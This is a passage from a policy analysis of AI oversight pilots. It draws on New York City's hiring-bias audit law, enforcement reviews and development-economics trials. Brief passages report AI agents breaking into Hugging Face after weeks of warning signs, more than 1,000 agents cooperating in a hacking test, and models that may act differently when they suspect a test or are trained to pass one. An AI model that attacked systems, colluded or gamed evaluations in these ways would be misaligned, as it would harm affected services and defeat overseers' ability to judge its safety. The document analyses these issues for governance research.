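### Which results employers published

The published results looked better than auditors' accounts of the market. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups but took it down before the students began their search.

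Selective publication can produce such a difference even if every auditor is honest. Suppose 40 of 100 audits contain a ratio below 0.8, and employers publish only 5% of those but half of the other 60. Readers then see two audits with a ratio below 0.8 and 30 without one, so about 6% of published audits contain a low ratio, compared with 40% of all audits.

The two pieces of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because the auditors were talking about tools while the researchers counted ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. The nine low ratios could all belong to one report or be spread over nine of the 13, so 98% of ratios could pass while most tools fail for at least one group. Employers had left out another 20% of ratios because the groups were small, and many of these concerned Indigenous applicants. Selective publication probably happened, since auditors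 described it directly, but the published ratios are weak evidence of its extent.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The review rechecked the department's work, much as the back-checks in Gujarat rechecked the work of auditors. The department had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper.

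The 17 are possible violations, and one company may account for several. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the possible violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells such audits and would benefit from strict enforcement, but the numbers they report match DLA Piper's.

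The choice of companies matters more than the exact count. The department took the 32 companies from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits, so it was checking the firms that had complied most visibly. Employers that had posted nothing were not on the lists and were not reviewed.

### Why the law worked so poorly

The narrow definition is probably the most important reason. Wright and colleagues surveyed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that completed the survey said the law did not apply to them. Firms that felt sure of their position may have been more willing to answer, so the true share could be lower. Under the definition, coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives to a score, which only the employer knows. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer explaining why its software was not covered.

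Relying on complaints for enforcement makes this worse. The Comptroller found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring software in the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). New Yorkers do complain about other problems at work, and DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics* lists 2,494 complaints in 2025, including 525 about protected time off. Workers know when they are refused sick leave, but rejected applicants rarely know whether software played a part in the decision, let alone how much weight it had.

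Those who did suspect something had trouble reporting it. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga, then head of the department, told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first". The department could have asked the city's technology office for help in judging violations, but the Comptroller found that it had not done so for the 32 companies.

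Sources disagree about whether the department could investigate violations proactively. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive investigations but the department rarely conducted them. The Comptroller's view seems more likely to be correct, since the department reviewed 32 companies after receiving only two complaints.

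Inspectors could reduce null compliance with a small sample. If they visited 50 randomly chosen employers that had posted no audit and found none using covered software, the true share of violators among such employers would very probably be below 6%. The department told the Comptroller that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was very unlikely to have any without inspections of this kind.

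Small fines are a less convincing explanation. They run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted a year could cost up to $547,500. Wright and colleagues argue that employers may still prefer this risk to publishing a bad audit, because a discrimination case could cost much more. But one federal case they cite, against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, settled for $365,000, less than the maximum fine for a year-long violation. The likelihood of a fine probably matters more than its size, since a 1% chance of paying that maximum has an expected cost of about $5,500 a year.

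Employers also choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform. This could make audits too lenient, and auditor independence was among the Comptroller's concerns. But this arrangement explains little about the missing audits, because even an honest auditor cannot stop an employer from withholding a bad result. Gujarat's auditors had to send their reports to the regulator, while New York has no central place to file them.

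### Changes in 2026

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of published audits and more use of the technology office's expertise. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also did not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

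A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, then appointed a much more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, says the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are an early focus. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. In May a council member proposed an AI oversight office within the department, which would receive complaints and recommend enforcement but could not impose fines.

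These changes address the shortage of staff and the lack of will. Better complaint handling will help less, because applicants still cannot see how an employer weighs a score. Levine could do more by using the extra staff to inspect employers that have posted nothing. Under his predecessor, the department refused to plan such inspections.

### The case for the law

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Avoiding the tools reduces bias from software, but it may not reduce discrimination, because the people who replace the software may be just as biased and nobody audits them.

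The law also created a market for audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that the authors' firm built to automate the required tests. The firm has a product to sell, but the paper identifies problems with the tests that other cities could avoid, including gaps in the data and in the groups that audits cover. Before the law, there was little public evidence that could reveal such problems.

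Despite their criticism, Wright and colleagues think the law's most promising effect is that it makes employers measure what their software does. They recommend that future laws cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the score, and require reports in a standard format in one public repository. These fairly simple changes would remove much of the ambiguity. New York's law requires only that employers disclose the results, whereas Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

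### From thousands of employers to a few developers

A law for frontier AI would cover perhaps a dozen developers instead of thousands of employers, which would make some of this much easier. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly build frontier models, and a regulator could contact every such company in a day. New York also put its duties on employers, most of which lease their software and cannot see how the vendor trained it, whereas a developer has full access to its own model. The 5% figure is therefore a poor forecast of how many developers would publish a legally required report.

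Null compliance could still arise when it is unclear which models and safeguards a rule covers. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, and the company answered that the disputed requirement did not apply to the model in question. The secret threshold in the federal testing framework creates the same ambiguity. A regulator could prevent much of this by deciding itself which models are covered and publishing the list.

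Other difficulties may be greater for AI developers. The impact ratio has a simple, agreed formula, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules still largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Evaluators who look for deception in frontier models have no agreed formula, so they would have even more discretion.

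Each exception is also more serious when there are few companies to audit. If one employer in a thousand avoids an audit, the harm is limited to its own applicants, but a frontier developer that avoids one may be the developer, out of only twelve, with the most dangerous model.

Developers would also have the same reason as New York's employers to keep bad results private, since a published finding can become evidence in a lawsuit. Lawmakers could offer a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability for what they disclose. That might produce more honest reports, but it could shield a company that knew of a danger and did nothing. Requiring developers to send the full results to a regulator would avoid some of this conflict, if the regulator has staff who can understand them and is willing to act on them.

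## What AI oversight pilots can and cannot show

New York City's officials reviewed only employers that had published an audit, so they learned almost nothing about those that had not. Most of the other cases had a similar blind spot. The table shows what changed in each case, whether through growth, time or higher stakes, and which measures hid or revealed the change.

| What was tried | What changed | Measure that hid the change | Measure that revealed it |
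|---|---|---|---|
| Contract teachers in Kenya | The employer, from a charity to a ministry in a union dispute | Share of schools that hired a teacher | Pupils' test scores |
| Migration loans in Bangladesh | Loan officers had too many households to follow up | Loans made and trips taken | Migration compared with villages without loans |
| Monitoring nurses in Udaipur | Officials excused more absences as time passed | Recorded absences | Unannounced visits |
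| Assigned auditors in Gujarat | The state left out the back-checks | Announcement of the reform | Outside reviews; nobody has measured the effect |
| Preventing infections in intensive care | England joined in when rates were already falling | Rates before and after | Rates in units still waiting to join |
| Surgical checklist | A ministry made hospitals report how often they used it | Reported compliance | Deaths and complications |
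| White House commitments | Less prepared companies signed | Number of signatories | Scores for each company's published evidence |
| Government testing of AI models | The government began to restrict releases | Number of developers with agreements | The withdrawal of two models |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Access deepened, but only at companies that agreed | Companies' public summaries | Internal code and unredacted reports |
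| AI agents in a hacking test | More than 1,000 agents began to cooperate | Each agent's score | The agents' messages and written reasoning |
| Bias audits in New York | The duty covered employers that had not volunteered | Results of published audits | The Comptroller's review and interviews with auditors |

Most of the misleading measures were counts that programmes already kept for administration, such as the number of loans, signatures or completed forms, so collecting them took almost no extra work. The better measures usually required a comparison group, or an outsider who could examine evidence beyond the programme's own records. In AI oversight, outsiders usually need the company's permission to do that.

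These cases are not a random sample, and people write more about programmes that disappoint. The table shows where an effect might be lost, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely this is for an AI pilot.

### What a pilot can establish

One success is enough to show that a procedure is feasible. Government testers have found serious flaws that developers had missed, so no further pilot is needed to show that they can.

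A disappointing result under good conditions is also informative. METR had eleven weeks, internal data and helpful employees when it estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, but its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. An evaluator with less access is unlikely to be more precise.

Pilots can also show which kinds of access produce which findings. Reviewers at OpenAI found gaps in its internal monitoring by reading code and documentation that customers never see. At Anthropic, METR needed only an unredacted report to learn that a figure described as "less than two" was almost two. Having two teams with different levels of access examine the same question would greatly help lawmakers decide what evaluators should be entitled to see.

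The cost of a pilot is easy to record but is often too low to be a good estimate of the cost at full scale. Al-Ubaydli and List, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, give the example of Saudi Arabia, which has considered teaching Chinese to every schoolchild. A small trial could employ qualified teachers who already live there, while a national programme would probably have to pay teachers to move. They add that researchers can make a programme look cheap by overworking their doctoral students. METR charged Anthropic no fee for its main assessment, and AI companies also want to hire the specialists who do this work, so a permanent oversight system would probably have to pay more for it.

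Finally, pilots show how companies respond when they take part willingly, which gives a rough upper limit on how much others will cooperate. Anthropic invited METR in and still removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A company that did not want evaluators would probably withhold at least as much.

### Unwilling companies, costly findings and long periods

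A voluntary pilot leaves out the companies that refused to join. This matters more in oversight than in most social programmes, because people who dislike a rule look for ways around it. Al-Ubaydli and List use the Maginot Line, France's fortifications along the German border, as an example of failure at scale. On the narrow fronts of the First World War, attackers could only advance or retreat, but in 1940 the German army went around the line through Belgium. This simplifies the history, since French planners had expected an attack through Belgium, but the comparison suits AI rules well. A developer can avoid a rule about public releases by keeping its best model for internal use, or avoid a rule that covers only closed models by publishing the weights.

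Pilots have also produced hardly any cases in which an evaluator's finding cost a company months of revenue. Research on credit ratings suggests that evaluators may behave differently when more money is involved. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose. An evaluator who reports small flaws honestly may therefore still hesitate to report a large one, particularly if the company can end the evaluator's access.

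The existing AI projects are also too short to show whether supervision lasts. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI runs for four months and Transluce's for six weeks. Monitoring of nurses in Udaipur was still working after four months, and in the clinics with two nurses it worked for more than a year before the effect disappeared. A company's first evaluators also arrive while senior managers and the press are paying attention. Later evaluators may deal with a manager who never agreed to the arrangement and has a product to launch.

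### Rare disasters

Suppose that a government tests 30 models, their developers release them, and none causes a disaster. If each release has the same probability *p* of causing one, and the releases are independent, the probability of 30 releases without a disaster is (1 − *p*)³⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05

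*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 30 tests, the limit is about 3/30, or 10%.

That 10% is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. But a 10% limit is far too high to be reassuring about a disaster. Lowering it to 1% takes 300 clean releases, and to 0.1% takes 3,000. At a hypothetical rate of 24 releases a year, 3,000 would take 125 years.

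A real danger could easily escape notice in a pilot. If one release in 100 causes a disaster, 30 releases will pass without one 74% of the time. But if the programme continues for five years at 24 releases a year, the chance of at least one disaster is 70%:

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ = 70%

Even the 10% limit is valid only if the 30 cases are independent and future cases resemble them. Suppose the 30 models came from five developers, and each developer's models were so alike that they would all be safe or all be dangerous. The government would then have only five independent cases, and the upper limit would rise to 45%. The rule also cannot account for the possibility that the next model is much more capable, or that thousands of copies work together in a way nobody tested.

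Running more tests on each model helps detect some dangers. If a model misbehaves at random in one run out of 1,000, testers can detect this with several thousand runs, as long as the model behaves the same way when it suspects a test. But if the danger depends on a situation the testers didn't think of, repeating the same test won't reveal it.

Smaller incidents and near misses are more useful because they happen more often. OpenAI's agents had behaved in worrying ways for two months before they broke into Hugging Face, and their traffic caused an outage days before the attack. A pilot could measure how often such warnings occur, how quickly a company notices them and whether its fixes work. These measurements would not give the probability of a disaster, since nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each disaster. They could still show that a company repeatedly misses small warnings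 and is therefore unlikely to catch a large one.

### Counting the models tested

Governments often report how many models they have tested, much as the managers in Bangladesh counted loans, and the count can mislead for the same reasons.

In AI testing, the always-takers are models whose developers would have found and fixed the important flaws without outside testing. The compliers are models that become safer because of the outside test, and the never-takers are models whose developers ignore the findings. When a company fixes a flaw that an outside tester reported, the tester cannot know whether the company's own staff would soon have found it.

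Suppose that testers examine 20 models in a year. Fourteen would have been equally safe without the test, four become safer because of it, and the developers of the other two ignore the results. The next year, the agency's managers want more models tested, so the testers add 20 minor versions from the most helpful developers and spend half as long on each model. The number of models tested doubles to 40, but only three become safer because of a test, down from four.

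Mitchell and colleagues point out that this problem can arise even with a good programme and competent staff. Hiring better testers would not solve it if their managers still rewarded them for the number of models they tested.

An agency could get a better measure by asking each developer to deposit a list of known flaws and planned repairs before the outside test begins. Anyone with access to that list and the test results could then see which flaws only the outside testers had found, and whether the developer changed its plans. The developer might have found some of those flaws later anyway, so the comparison would somewhat overstate the test's effect. It could also understate the effect, because a developer that expects a test may prepare more carefully. Some English hospitals may similarly have reduced infections in anticipation of joining the national programme.

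### How well the analogy holds

AI oversight will probably be easier to extend than a social programme. The trial in Kenya covered 192 of the country's roughly 20,000 primary schools, whereas the US testing agreements covered five of perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers by May 2026. If a pilot includes most of the companies that a law would cover, regulators have to guess much less about the rest.

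The share of developers that a pilot covers is a poor measure of protection if the developers left out are more dangerous. Suppose that ten of 12 developers take part and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a serious accident, while the two outside each have a 5% chance. Without oversight, the expected number of accidents is 0.20 a year. If oversight halves the risk at the ten participants, the number falls to 0.15. Overseeing 83% of developers therefore reduces the expected number of accidents by only 25%.

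The companies that volunteer may instead account for most of the danger, since those with the most capable models have mostly agreed to some kind of testing. Whether they do depends on how careful the other companies are and how far behind they stay, and a pilot among volunteers provides no information about either.

Automation is another advantage, because a program that attacks a model's safeguards can run on the hundredth model exactly as it ran on the first, whereas a good teacher cannot be copied. This removes much of the usual loss of fidelity, though people can still change the result. Issues in Science and Technology describes a smart thermostat from Opower and Honeywell that was expected to save a lot of energy by turning itself down when people were out and at peak hours. The savings did not appear, because most customers undid the settings. Similarly, an automated test can run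 perfectly and still lose its value if developers train their models to pass it or if nobody acts on the results.

Lawmakers can also compel companies to take part, which would remove the problem of relying on volunteers. A regulator can order a company to hand over documents, whereas Kenya's ministry could hardly have required motivation from its teachers. A law is less effective at getting candid explanations from employees. With so few AI developers, regulators would mostly avoid New York's difficulty in telling whom its law covered.

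AI oversight is harder than most social programmes because AI changes so quickly. Children learn to read in much the same way as they did ten years ago, so an old reading trial can still be useful, but AI models may change greatly during a single pilot.

The analogy with earlier governance pilots works best for people and institutions. Overworked officials, companies with money at stake and staff judged by what is easy to count are likely to behave in AI oversight much as they have elsewhere. The analogy is weaker for the tests themselves, which software may make much cheaper, and weaker still for the behaviour of future models, which a trial of teachers or nurses cannot help predict.

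### Testing under the conditions expected at scale

An ordinary A/B test compares no programme (A) with the programme under favourable conditions (B). Al-Ubaydli and List propose adding an "option C", the programme under the conditions it will probably face at scale. Researchers would first ask why the programme might fail when expanded, then build those difficulties into the pilot.

List and his colleagues expected that a programme in thousands of schools could not rely on exceptional teachers, so at their preschool near Chicago they hired the kind of teachers who would normally apply for jobs in that district. Because a few turned out to be excellent, the trial also showed what the curriculum could achieve with the best teachers.

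This sounds sensible, but the evidence is mostly examples, several from List's own work. Nobody appears to have compared pilots designed this way with ordinary ones to see which lose less of their effect when scaled up. The 47 pairs of health trials indirectly support the approach, but favourable conditions seemed to explain only part of the loss in those trials, so option C would probably prevent only part of it.

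Al-Ubaydli and List concede that option C costs more at the start. They also worry that officials will give expensive trials to famous professors at elite institutions, because a well-known name protects the official if the trial fails. AI oversight already relies heavily on a few organisations, and larger pilots could strengthen their position.

The Kenyan trial was close to option C, because it tested the ministry alongside the charity World Vision and varied the teachers' contracts. It revealed problems that a trial run only by the charity would have missed. Bold and colleagues found that pupils gained the most, about 0.4 standard deviations, when teachers received the higher salary and the school committee had training, though that estimate comes from only 16 schools. The government could not wait for the results, so the trial's better design did not help it. It hired 18,000 teachers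 and left out the committee training.

For AI, option C might mean having METR's specialists and a team from an ordinary consulting firm carry out the same assessment, with only as many days as a regulator could give every release. The organisers would also decide beforehand what would follow a bad result, such as a one-month delay. If the consulting team missed most of what METR's team found, lawmakers would know not to require such assessments everywhere until more people were trained.

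Unwilling companies are the hardest condition to include, because they do not volunteer for pilots. Some legal power would have to exist first.

### Larger experiments and repeated redesign

*Experimentation at Scale* (2017), by the economists Karthik Muralidharan and Paul Niehaus, makes a related proposal. It calls for more trials that represent the whole population a policy will affect, use the organisation that will run it, and randomly assign large units such as districts, so that effects on wages or neighbours become visible. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar had earlier tested biometric payment cards for welfare recipients in Andhra Pradesh. The state government introduced the cards in randomly chosen subdistricts, in a trial area with about 19 million people. Payments became faster and less of the money went missing. Because the government ran the system across such a large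 area, this is much better evidence about a state-wide policy than a charity's trial in a few villages would be.

There are too few frontier developers to copy this directly. Suppose a regulator randomly chose six of 12 developers to follow a new rule, and five of those six fixed a certain kind of flaw within a month, compared with one of the other six. Even a difference this large would not quite be statistically significant. If the rule had no effect and the same six companies would have fixed the flaw anyway, a random split would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

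Regulators could randomise other things, such as which releases get a longer test or which evaluator examines them. Randomising test length could show whether evaluators find more in 30 days than in ten. Such trials would be less informative about the overall effect of testing, because a developer that learns from one test will probably improve its untested models too.

If a large experiment is impractical, researchers can redesign a programme each time it fails. The best-known example is Teaching at the Right Level, developed by the Indian charity Pratham. It groups children by what they can do instead of by age, so a ten-year-old who cannot read a sentence practises reading sentences. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Abhijit Banerjee, Rukmini Banerji et al., 2017) describes its history.

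After a successful trial in two cities, Pratham tried using village volunteers. Children who came to the classes learned a lot, but few of those who needed help came. Pratham then trained government teachers in the state of Bihar. The teachers got good results in a summer camp but mostly returned to the standard curriculum during the school year. In the state of Haryana, schools set aside a special hour for the method and government supervisors supported the teachers, and pupils' reading improved. Pratham had found a version that government teachers could deliver, although the simplest ways of handing the method over to them had failed.

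The American Economic Association describes ten years of scaling up the programme, with several rounds of randomised trials and many adjustments. The programme's goal never changed, which was a great advantage because researchers could ask children to read a short paragraph after each redesign and compare the results with earlier ones. AI evaluators have no equally simple measure of whether a model is safe, and the models would change greatly between rounds.

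Repeated redesign works better for the procedures of AI oversight than for its tests. Over several rounds, evaluators can learn how to word a request for documents, how long a company needs to check a draft, or who should receive an urgent warning. Those lessons will mostly still apply to the next model.

### Randomly assigned auditors

Assigning auditors at random is the only proposal here supported by a randomised trial of an oversight system. In that trial, in Gujarat, false reports fell by about 80%. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no other enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of auditors whom companies choose and pay. Even after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the financial regulator had supported this.

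The trial does not show that random assignment works on its own. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher pay reduced corruption only when officials were reasonably likely to be audited. That supports their view that better pay for auditors must be combined with back-checks.

Governments can easily announce a complete reform and carry out only part of it. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reported that the new guidelines required someone to double-check auditors' work, but 3ie found that these back-checks had still not begun in 2019. An AI regulator that copied only the lottery for assigning auditors would have little reason to expect Gujarat's results. Back-checks may be easier to copy than the lottery because there are so few qualified evaluators.

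### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with temporary relief from some rules. It is unrelated to the closed computing environments where developers test agents. Financial regulators popularized the idea, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* cites a count of more than 60 sandboxes for AI, data and technology by February 2025.

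Sandboxes can produce practical lessons. Spain used one to turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into specific steps, and published the resulting guidance in December 2025. In Singapore, 16 specialist testers worked with 17 companies that use AI, and found that one chatbot handled questions in English safely but leaked confidential information when asked in Mandarin. Testers elsewhere can use that finding immediately, whatever the company's reason for joining.

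It is much less clear whether sandboxes make the public safer. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues (2024) found that firms in Britain's financial sandbox raised about 15% more capital after they joined. This benefits the firms, and it might reflect better products or simply the regulator's apparent approval. The OECD acknowledges that the effects of AI sandboxes are difficult to measure. Even South Korea, which has long experience with regulatory experiments, has found it hard to turn their results into better rules.

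Companies also need a reason to join a sandbox. Israel offers them grants, and participants in the EU can avoid administrative fines, although they remain liable for harm to others. The OECD warns that very strict conditions discourage companies, especially small ones, and that companies may look for the most permissive country. Sandboxes are therefore likely to attract firms that want advice, money or a regulator's approval. A frontier developer with lawyers and ample capital may want none of these, so sandboxes will probably be more useful for hospital software and chatbots than for the most capable models.

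### Building institutions or delaying law

Some supporters value pilots less for their results than for the expertise and organisations they build. Britain's institute began with almost no experience of testing frontier models and now has more than 100 technical staff, who could start carrying out a testing law if Parliament passed one. Gujarat's audit reform also built on existing audit firms. Two states without such firms considered similar schemes but did not adopt them.

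This benefit lasts only if the pilot leads to something permanent. *Beyond pilots and policy labs* (Radosevic, Tsekouras and Wostner, 2026) argues that a pilot usually depends on temporary money, special support and unusual people, and that its success does not settle who will run or pay for the programme afterwards. The paper adds that even good monitoring does not by itself give anyone the means to make decisions based on the results. It recommends lasting partnerships between governments, companies and universities that keep experimenting as they grow.

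Radosevic and colleagues write about regional innovation policy, such as building a local battery industry, and base their argument on four European programmes whose partners mostly wanted the same thing. Their explanation of why pilots end without consequences applies well to AI testing. Their remedy of close partnership is riskier there because, although it helps a government attract a battery factory, it can make officials who oversee AI reluctant to report bad news about a partner.

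Critics fear that companies and governments will use pilots as a reason to postpone legislation. While a trial is under way, a legislator can say it is too early to act. The philosopher David Collingridge described a related dilemma in 1980: a new technology is easy to control, but people don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. Each year of piloting adds knowledge but also gives companies another year to build businesses around the existing rules.

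The record on AI is mixed. The White House's voluntary commitments of 2023 had not led to the promised federal law three years later. But Congress was at an impasse, so it might not have passed a law even without the commitments. In California, voluntary practice seems to have helped, since the state's law requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that companies had already promised in Seoul.

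Lawmakers can pass a law before a pilot is finished. The law could give a regulator the power to inspect every frontier developer, start inspections with three or four chosen by lottery, and extend them to the rest on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to stop the expansion. The regulator would learn from some companies that would not have volunteered, and those companies could not end the pilot by withdrawing. The law might still specify the wrong tests, so it would be safer for the statute to guarantee access and let the regulator revise the tests as models change.
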